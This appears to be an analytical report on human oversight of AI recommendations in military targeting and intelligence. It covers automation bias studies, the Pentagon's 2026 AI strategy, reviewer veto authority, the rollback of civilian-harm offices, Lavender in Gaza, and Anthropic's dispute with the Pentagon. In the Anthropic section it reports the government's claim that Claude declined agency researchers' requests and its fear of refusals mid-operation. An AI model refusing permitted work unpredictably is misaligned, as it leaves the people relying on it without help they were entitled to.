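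Wong and Gerras, two retired officers teaching at the Army War College, spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, as well as staff in the Pentagon. Many at first denied ever making a false report, but after about twenty minutes they usually started to describe how they did it. In one unit a soldier took the same online course nine times so that his whole squad would have certificates. Another unit met its quarterly sexual assault training requirement by gathering soldiers around a radio and telling them not to touch girls. Officers routinely invented dates for counselling sessions that never took place.

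The people who received these reports knew they were unreliable. "We don't trust our compliance data," one officer on the Army staff told Wong and Gerras, who called the arrangement "mutually agreed deception". In the formula, *q* was close to zero because headquarters didn't check, and *D* was large because a commander who admitted to 85% would stand out among colleagues reporting 100%. The Army was shrinking at the time, and officers were competing to stay in it.

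Officers often defended false reports by saying that the requirements were pointless. One said that reports of enemy contact and casualties were prompt and accurate because everyone could see what they were for. But obvious stakes may not be enough to keep reports on targeting accurate, since another officer said that some units didn't report contact with the enemy because every report required an illustrated slide. A captain described pasting an old slide into a new report whenever two incidents looked similar, so his superiors no longer got a true picture of events.

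Wong and Gerras attribute the ease of false reporting partly to repetition and distance. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for something that didn't happen, but less so by the fiftieth. They argue that it is also easier to tick a box than to lie to a superior's face. Both conditions apply to an analyst who confirms 300 matches a day on a screen, because each confirmation amounts to telling someone she can't see that she checked.

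The study includes no survey or error rate, so it can't show how common false reporting was or how much harm it did. It is also more than ten years old, and officers chose what to discuss, with most talking about training records. A 1970 War College study had already found inaccurate reporting to be rampant. Wong and Gerras wanted the Army to cut its requirements and to verify minor matters by sampling or auditing instead of asking officers to vouch for them. Audits would raise *q*. With the figures used above, holding would become the better choice once auditors thoroughly checked more than one approval in ten.

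### Experiments on accountability and automation errors

If a low *q* encourages approval, people should make fewer errors when they expect to be held accountable for them. Psychologists have tested this with simulated flying. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on related work, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. The aid gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. It also failed to announce six other events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

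The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84. But they had little reason to look beyond the aid, because the tracking task needed their constant attention and nobody would ask them to explain a mistake.

In an experiment published in 2000 as *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations than students who were not held accountable. Both kinds of accountability covered accuracy, so it would be a mistake to expect the same benefit from holding analysts accountable for turnaround time.

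*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar test in which 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated battle, using a decision aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable.

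The results for professionals were less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on airline-type pilots made no significant difference to their performance in flight scenarios. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation, but the researchers found that link only in a later analysis, and those pilots may just have been more careful. Working pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand for an explanation may add little. Officers and analysts may be in the same position.

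*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. In earlier work the experimenter had been present as an authority figure, which is seldom the case during a shift in an operations centre, and most experiments were short. Wilkins had 40 people play a cooperative computer game and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The two groups' scores differed, but Wilkins called the results inconclusive, and the game didn't test whether people caught a machine's errors.

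It also matters whom the reviewer answers to. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would be held accountable, and didn't know their audience's views. A reviewer in a command usually knows what the commander wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people who try to anticipate someone else's preferences can make worse decisions. If the analyst answers only to a team leader who wants to get through the list, more accountability could produce more approvals.

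*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces overreliance on AI advice to misaligned incentives in the way designers set up AI-assisted decisions. In a test of alternative incentives on 180 people, those that varied reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of person and machine, while fixed incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's warning, and it suggests that an agency couldn't simply pay its analysts a bonus for each match they returned.

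The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Even this small version of *D* changed their behaviour. An approval screen has the same effect if it requires a written reason for "return" but only a single click for "confirm".

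Differences between studies also suggest that incentives explain some of what researchers call automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers, who are paid by the task and have no stake in the answer. Studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. But experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison can't show whether they were less biased because they had more reason to check the answers or because they were better able to.

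### What the Pentagon's 2026 strategy measures

The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum from Hegseth, aims to make the American armed forces "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). It starts seven "pace-setting projects", one of which will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, up to and including strikes.

The department's chief digital and AI office must set metrics for how fast these projects deploy and how long their operating cycles take, and report them to the deputy secretary every month. It will rank a longer list of projects by speed and impact. It must also measure how much people use each system and how the system affects the mission, and funding will depend largely on these measures. New models should reach users within 30 days of public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

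Hegseth's memorandum also makes refusal harder than approval. An office that denies the chief digital and AI office's request for data must justify the denial to an under secretary within seven days, but it needs no justification to grant the request. The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification, alongside contracting and hiring, as areas with "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

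The memorandum contains no measure of how often the systems are wrong or how often people catch the errors. "Mission impact" could cover accuracy if the office defines it that way, and the classified annexes may contain other measures. The memorandum does require benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, but these concern ideological bias. The rewards go to project leaders and their superiors, and no public evidence shows that they have changed any reviewer's decision. Still, project leaders influence how many reviewers a system has and what the approval screen shows. If their funding depends on speed and use, Holmström and Milgrom's model gives reason to expect them to put less effort into review.

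Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Models improve so quickly that forces using old ones are at a disadvantage. Operators find faults in new software within days, while a formal test programme might take years. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, as saying that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". Delay can also kill people, for example if slow certification keeps better missile-warning software off a ship.

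Critics answer that the department is speeding up the part of the process that gives people a chance to object. Anna Mysyshyn told the Lantos hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Annett and Giordano, writing from the department's own National Defense University, see the drive for rapid adoption as a change in who holds decision-making authority in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Brian Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, contrasts the Pentagon with software companies that work to an "error budget", under which they stop releasing new versions of a service that fails more often than an agreed limit until they have fixed it. He points out that in American AI-assisted operations no number of civilian deaths automatically suspends a system.

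The two sides are partly talking about different uses. Hegseth's comparison of risks is probably right for a model that drafts travel claims, but it is much harder to defend for software that nominates targets, and the memorandum treats both the same way. Hegseth also gives no estimate of either risk. The department will have monthly figures on speed but, as far as the public text shows, none on error, so its reports won't show whether he is wrong about which risk is greater. Adding an error rate to the monthly report would slow deployment very little.

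### Whether a cautious culture protects scrutiny

Intelligence officials often describe reluctance to use AI as a cultural problem. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported in January 2026 that Israel Soong, the CIA's deputy chief AI officer, considered culture and talent greater barriers to adoption there than technology. Soong also described a new AI governance board and wanted people kept in the loop at the most critical points. The agency is moving from years-long deliberations to quick experiments.

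*Just Security's Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*, an essay that a career intelligence official wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, explains the reluctance. Officers in the field can't avoid risk, so they learn to manage it. Headquarters staff who handle budgets, contracts and hiring can avoid it by keeping to familiar procedures. If a project fails, they may lose money, reputation or even their position. The threat of these losses is an incentive, though the essay calls it culture.

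The same essay contains a good argument for some of the caution. A small slip in intelligence work, such as forgetting to check a database of known terrorists, can be disastrous, so agencies put great weight on security, preparation and tradecraft (the profession's working methods). An analyst trained this way will ask which intercept supports a claim before she repeats it, including a claim in a language model's summary. A manager who measures adoption by counting users may record her as resisting change.

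An agency can tell whether an objection is useful scrutiny by asking what would resolve it. An analyst who won't use an AI summary until it shows her the intercepts has found a fault in the product. A contracts officer who distrusts anything built outside the agency won't be persuaded by evidence of accuracy, so the agency can overrule him without losing a check on errors. Rewards for adoption put the same pressure on both of them to drop their objections.

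An agency can also be too cautious about buying AI and careless in using it. Everyone can see when a project fails, and the sponsoring official's name is on the contract, so *q* is high and the official has good reason to hesitate. A wrongly confirmed voice match, however, may never come to light. Caution at headquarters therefore does little to help the analyst once the agency has bought the software and her queue starts to fill.

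Neither account describes a case in which reluctant staff stopped a faulty system, or measures the losses the delays caused. Both come from people who want agencies to adopt AI faster. A CIA manager could learn more by asking officers why they decline to use a tool, and reading their answers before treating low use as a failing.

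## Who has the authority to refuse or stop an AI system

The voice-matching analyst could return a match she doubted, but her team leader then confirmed it, so her authority on paper to refuse had no effect. Organisations use "authority" to mean several different things, and a reviewer may have one of them without the others.

### Responsibility, advice, veto and protection

| What the person has | What it means | How to check for it |
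|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | They answer for the decision if it goes wrong | Ask whose name an investigator would find on the record |
| A right to advise | Someone must hear their objection before deciding | Ask whether the decision-maker has to wait for the objection and reply to it |
| A power to veto | Their refusal stops the action, and nobody who wants the action can overturn it | Look at what happened after the last twenty refusals |
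| Protection | Refusing doesn't damage their career | Find out who writes their appraisal, and what became of the last person who refused |

Suppose a headquarters uses software that proposes 200 targets a day. A captain reviews them, and the rules let her refuse any of them. Every refusal goes to the colonel who commands the operation, and his general judges him on how many targets his unit strikes within a day of finding them. In the first week the captain refuses 20 of the 1,400 proposals. The colonel reinstates 18 and lets two refusals stand because another unit has already hit those buildings. Each refusal also requires a written justification and an awkward phone call. By the third month she refuses three a week because refusing takes effort and rarely changes the outcome, but a staff officer who looks at the figures concludes that the software has improved.

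The captain is responsible because her name is on every approval. She has a right to advise, since the colonel reads her reasons. But she has no veto, because the colonel wants the strikes and overturns her refusals. If he also writes her appraisal, she has no protection.

Fixing only one of these problems does little. If her refusals became final but the colonel still wrote her appraisal, she could rarely use her veto without risking a bad one. If someone else wrote the appraisal but the colonel could still reinstate targets, she could object safely, but the strikes would go ahead. The headquarters could fix both problems by sending disputed refusals to an officer outside the operation, whose appraisal doesn't depend on the number of strikes, and by having the captain's branch assess her.

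Most of the people who oversee American targeting can only advise. According to Lyngaas, commanders are legally responsible for limiting civilian casualties whatever technology they use, and they draw on advice from judge advocates. A commander may reject that advice. In practice a lawyer's objection may carry great weight, but that depends on the commander and on what happens to lawyers who give unwelcome advice.

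### The authority gradient

Someone with a real veto may still keep quiet in front of a superior. An authority gradient is a difference in rank or standing large enough to stop a junior person from objecting. It differs from a career incentive because a junior officer with nothing to lose may still find it impossible to contradict a colonel. The British psychologist Elwyn Edwards applied the idea to airline cockpits in the 1970s. Cockpits are a good place to study it because the first officer has the same instruments as the captain and a second set of controls.

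The best-known case is the collision at Tenerife in March 1977, which killed 583 people. A KLM captain, one of the airline's senior instructors, began his take-off in fog while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. Moments earlier, his first officer had stopped him from leaving without clearance. This time the flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain emphatically said yes, and nobody objected again.

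One crash can't show how often first officers fail to challenge a captain. In 1971 Harper, Kidera and Cullen published a simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the first officer didn't take over. Some first officers may not have noticed the problem, so reluctance to challenge a captain may not explain all of those crashes. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on 37 major accidents involving crew error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them, though captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. In 31 of the 37, the crew had failed to monitor or challenge an error properly. These figures fit the idea that first officers find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse, but captains also tend to fly the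 difficult landings themselves.

Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains captains to invite objections and junior crew to persist with them. Reviews by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that crews like the training and often work together better in simulators afterwards. The reviews couldn't establish that it prevents accidents, because accidents are too rare and have too many other causes.

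In one respect, the authority gradient should be a bigger problem in a command post than in a cockpit. First officers have a strong reason to speak up because they die in the crashes they fail to prevent, yet some still stay silent. An analyst who lets a bad target through is not in that danger. Software can steepen the gradient further if it shows a proposal to the commander first, because a reviewer who doubts the target then has to contradict a superior who has already spoken in favour of it. A reviewer who sees the proposal first only has to disagree with the software, and changing the order requires no extra resources.

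### The moral crumple zone

The person who failed to stop the error may also take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a technology they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

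One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

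Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then stopped because the computer rejected the extreme readings as invalid. Whenever he correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that this left the pilots as the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

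Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, and she points out that automation has made flying much safer overall. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it applies. The idea concerns public blame more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose technicians largely escaped blame. They had no way to see the fault, and investigators had worked for months before the story became public.

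The 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona partly supports the idea. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. But federal investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat.

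The Pentagon's position is that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", as an official told Lyngaas. This is hard to fault as law, because software cannot be court-martialled. American aviation rules similarly make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, but Elish argues that engineers have since spread control of the aircraft far more widely than regulators have spread responsibility. An inquiry into a bad strike can guard against this mismatch by establishing what the reviewer could see and what she could have stopped, then asking the same about whoever set the length of her queue, chose what appeared on her screen and accepted the system from its supplier.

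### Why the reporting line matters

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked why NASA's safety staff had said so little about the foam that had been striking the shuttle for years. It concluded that their silence had "undermined oversight" and that they couldn't provide the checks and balances that were their job. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety work, so safety staff depended on the managers whose schedule they might delay.

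The board recommended an independent technical authority. Only this body could grant waivers from technical standards, according to the recommendation published by Spaceflight Now. It would also decide what counts as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," the board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick in FlightGlobal.

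Control over waivers matters because managers who can excuse themselves from a standard will tend to do so when they are behind schedule. The power to define an anomaly is less obvious but may matter more. If a programme office can record a wrong match as operator error, nobody will investigate the model. The Pentagon's current arrangement is nearly the opposite of what the board proposed. Its Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements and exists to speed up AI projects.

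NASA's launch of the shuttle Discovery in 2006 shows how an independent objection can work without a veto. In June, the agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, formally recommended against the launch because they were worried about foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, since a flight with a small chance of disaster usually succeeds. Still, it was clear who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk. The objection didn't end Scolese's career, and he was NASA's acting administrator less than three years later.

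The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let engineers employed by manufacturers approve some work on its behalf, because it can't match their numbers or their knowledge of the aircraft. Under the older system, the FAA chose many of these engineers itself, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing held a broader delegation under which the company selected the engineers and they reported to its managers. The 737 MAX was certified under this arrangement. In 2018 and 2019, two new MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

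Some Boeing engineers were responsible to the FAA and had the power to withhold approval, but Boeing controlled their careers. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, in an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the engineers who responded reported undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that several of the engineers knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software and called the result catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA.

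The reporting line explains only part of what went wrong with the MAX. The FAA had kept some decisions for itself but made them badly because Boeing hadn't told it how much stronger the software had become during development. Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the engineers Boeing selects and forbids managers to interfere with them. A defence ministry that let the supplier of a targeting model certify the model's accuracy would need similar safeguards, as well as its own test data so that its reviewers didn't have to rely on what the supplier showed them.

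### American civilian-harm oversight from 2022 to 2026

The Pentagon recently set up offices to reduce the number of civilians its operations kill, then largely stopped running them. The official account comes from the Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Inspector General (2026), which examined the programme between October 2024 and September 2025.

The department's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, released on 25 August 2022, set 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. It created a senior steering committee, specialist posts in the commands, a database of incidents and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress then required by law. It also called for red teams, independent groups that look for mistakes in a plan, to help commands avoid misidentifying targets. These offices gave advice, training and analysis, but none could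 veto a strike, and they depended on commanders to use their work.

By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. The programme already had faults. More than a dozen parts of the department had trouble hiring, testers found the database unusable, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide who was responsible for each action. An official admitted that the progress data were incomplete and inaccurate. In March 2024, under the previous administration, Congress's auditors had recommended performance goals, but the department had refused to set them.

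Then it went backwards:

- **January 2025.** President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with many others, citing changed priorities. In September a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone. Appointing a successor took nearly a year, according to Just Security.
- **February 2025.** Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and didn't act as roadblocks. In the same month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing or shrinking the Center, and the Army secretary also proposed scrapping the plan.
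- **May and June 2025.** The department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center, and proposed a budget that cut the specialist posts.
- **By September 2025.** The steering committee hadn't met since December 2024. The Army had stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors, and the Center had lost many of its staff and leaders.

Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals in April 2026, but officials had acted as though he had. One command had largely shed its staff and functions by March 2025, and an official at another didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. A senior leader can therefore dismantle an oversight office without ordering anyone to close it. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the administration had ended the programme in 2025, which is a fair description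 for practical purposes.

The department disputes that it broke the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general in December 2025 that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the Center still had dedicated full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan and argued that the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. He expected a review of the Center to finish in January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of the year. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, also said the department already complied with federal law.

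In his report of 13 May 2026, the inspector general replied that the law requires the senior official to oversee compliance as well as hold the post, and that the Center lacked tools it needed for its legal duties. He warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy and recommended a compliance plan. The recommendation remained unresolved at publication. An inspector general can investigate and publish, but can't make the department hire anyone. A former head of harm assessment at the Center told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

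Officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands told the inspector general that cutting the programme would raise the risk of failed strikes, wasted munitions, damaged alliances and longer wars. This warning is hard to dismiss as politics, because the Joint Staff asked for many criticisms to be removed from the draft report but wanted the warning kept and attributed to itself.

None of this establishes how many people died as a result, or whether any of these offices reviewed the Minab target. By September 2026 the Pentagon hadn't released its findings on that strike. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced harm, but some of them had helped to build the programme. For AI, the loss of the database probably matters most, because the database would have given analysts standard records to check for errors that recur across commands.

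### Limits set by a supplier

The company that makes a model can also refuse, by writing limits into the contract, training the model to decline certain requests, or withholding updates. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had a dispute with the Pentagon over such limits in 2026. By then, Claude was part of the software that flagged potential targets in Iran, according to Lyngaas's sources.

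According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March under two separate laws. The designations allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work as well as its own.

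The government argues that a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker may forbid an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the court, as examples, that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that an operation the Department of War was considering would break its terms of use. The department feared that people would die if the model refused during a battle. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials and the law should decide how a country fights, because voters can't remove a company's executives.

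Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI and for insisting on narrow limits. It also argued that a supplier without malicious intent could not be a supply-chain risk, and that the department had less drastic options. Seventeen former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, supported it in court. They wrote that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before supplying reasons, and that other companies would now hesitate to build in safeguards.

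The courts have divided:

- On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that she called the designation unlawful retaliation. A permanent injunction now blocks it.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", so the majority didn't require malice. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. They also found that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not its public advocacy.

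The second designation therefore remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The strength of each side's argument depends on the kind of refusal. A department can see a contractual limit in advance and buy from someone else if it dislikes the terms. But a model can decline a request in the middle of an operation without warning, and the officer using it may have nobody to appeal to. The government's fear applies mainly to these mid-operation refusals, but Steptoe's summary of the evidence includes no refusal in combat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation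 Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model.

A supplier's limits on use are a poor substitute for a reviewer's veto. Anthropic's exceptions would have ruled out two kinds of use, but they wouldn't have stopped an officer from approving the wrong building as a target. The exceptions still matter because the law leaves so much open. American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so "all lawful uses" could include them. If the supplier can't refuse such a use, only people inside the government can, and its lawyers and inspectors have less protection than they had in 2024.

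### Whether divided authority costs battles

Many officers would object to giving reviewers a veto. Armed forces treat unity of command, which puts all the forces in an operation under one responsible commander, as a basic principle of war. If a captain can block a colonel's strike, the colonel no longer controls the operation he must answer for. Targets can escape while the two argue, and each can blame the other afterwards, the colonel citing the captain's approval and the captain citing the colonel's order.

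A well-known example of the objection comes from Seymour Hersh, who reported in the New Yorker in October 2001 that an American drone had found a convoy thought to be carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, on the first night of the war in Afghanistan. In Hersh's account, General Tommy Franks held off the strike on his lawyer's advice, and Omar got away. Other accounts differ, but even in this one the lawyer only advised Franks, who made the decision, so the case is as much an argument against cautious commanders as against vetoes.

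A veto only partly divides command, because the power to stop an action doesn't include the power to order a different one. Armed forces already accept vetoes. In coalition air campaigns, countries such as Britain and Australia post a "red card holder" at headquarters who can refuse to let their forces carry out a strike. American rules forbid anyone to handle a nuclear weapon alone. Some organisations that do hazardous work go further and let whoever knows most about the problem decide in a crisis, whatever their rank.

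The delay can also be small. Suppose the captain in the invented headquarters refused 20 of each day's 200 proposals, and the outside officer spent 15 minutes on each refusal. That would be five hours' work for one person, and the other 180 strikes would go ahead as before. In an emergency, the colonel could overrule a refusal immediately, provided he signed for it and the outside officer examined the case the next day. This keeps command with the colonel but removes the veto in urgent cases, and under pressure he may start to call everything urgent. The outside officer should therefore count the overrides and report the number to someone other than the colonel.

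The concern that review blurs responsibility is harder to address. The rules can state that a reviewer's approval doesn't reduce the commander's responsibility, but he may still look less carefully at a target that someone else has cleared. It helps if the reviewer judges one defined question, such as whether the software has identified the building correctly, and the commander decides whether to attack. An inquiry can then tell which of them made the mistake.

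The objection that a veto causes delay is strongest in defence. A ship's crew with seconds to shoot down a missile can't wait for consent, so a veto is only useful earlier, when someone decides whether the system is fit to go to sea and under what settings. A veto is easier to justify for planned strikes on buildings, because the target will usually still be there the next day and the harm from a mistake is permanent. Some fleeting targets would still escape because a reviewer refused wrongly or an appeal took too long. No army has published a count of these escapes or of the mistaken strikes that a veto would have stopped.

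## How much error the organisation tolerates

If a colonel lets a captain refuse to strike targets an AI recommends, the unit will miss some legitimate targets, but overruling the captain will lead it to hit some wrong buildings. No arrangement eliminates both kinds of error, so any organisation that acts on AI output accepts some mistakes, whether or not it has written down how many.

### Error rates, accepted harm and the treatment of staff

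"Tolerance for error" can mean three things. The first is an accepted error rate, the share of a system's outputs that may be wrong before the organisation stops relying on it. If the voice-matching agency keeps using software that is right 95 times in 100, it accepts an error rate of 5%.

Accepted harm is the damage to bystanders that an organisation will knowingly cause with one decision, even when the system has picked the right target. American forces have used a "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilians a commander may expect a strike to kill without needing permission from higher up. The Israeli equivalent is NAZA, a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage and the title of a 2026 documentary. "Twenty NAZA" means approval for up to 20 civilian deaths in killing one target, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'*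 (2026).

The phrase can also refer to how an organisation treats staff who make or report mistakes, which can differ completely from its attitude to error rates and harm. The voice-matching agency could keep its 5% software and put everyone who shares a phone with a suspect on the watchlist, yet dismiss an analyst who admits to confirming a wrong match. That combination can last a long time, because analysts who fear for their jobs stop reporting errors, and managers who hear of few errors see no reason to tighten anything. Airlines aim for the reverse, accepting very few errors in flight and trying to go easy on pilots who report them.

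### A careful reviewer and a hurried one

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the right ones. A hurried reviewer catches 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 1% of the right ones.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 90 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
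| Recommendations approved | 830 | 981 |
| Wrong ones among those approved | 20 (2.4%) | 90 (9.2%) |
| Share of rejections that were mistaken | 53% | 47% |

With no review, 10% of the approved recommendations would be wrong, so the hurried reviewer has barely improved on the software. But he looks better on almost everything a manager can easily count. He approves 18% more recommendations, agrees with the software 98% of the time, and gives his superiors 19 rejections to argue about instead of 170.

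A manager who investigates the rejections will be even more impressed with the hurried reviewer, because more than half of the careful reviewer's rejections were mistaken and she turned down ten times as many good recommendations as he did. Officers who wanted those targets will have complained about each rejection. The hurried reviewer's 90 wrong approvals will be found only if somebody re-examines what he approved.

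Replacing him with the careful reviewer would stop 70 more errors but lose 81 more good recommendations. Ignoring the extra time she takes, the change is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than 81/70, or about 1.16, times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A headquarters that prefers the hurried reviewer is therefore treating a strike on the wrong house as hardly worse than a missed target, a view few commanders would endorse in writing. For software that sorts foreign newspaper articles, however, the hurried reviewer may well be the right choice, because an irrelevant article wastes only a minute of an analyst's time.

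### The Lavender system in Gaza

In 2024 +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli army had accepted an error rate of about 10% in choosing people to kill. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described software that analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software was trained on data about known members.

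According to these officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that it had identified membership correctly in 90% of cases, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. If the 10% error rate held, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths.

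A sample of that size can estimate an error rate well; with 300 cases, the margin is roughly three percentage points either way. But the result applies only to the test conditions, which seem to have changed. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock explains that users can set the score above which a person becomes a target. An officer whom +972 calls B. said that his unit lowered this score on days without enough targets, and that the software then marked police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% figure is weak evidence of accuracy for people marked at a lower score. B. also said that most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, and it isn't clear whether the sample would have caught those mistakes.

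"Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. Another, B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target's voice was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check would catch the software's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked the wrong man.

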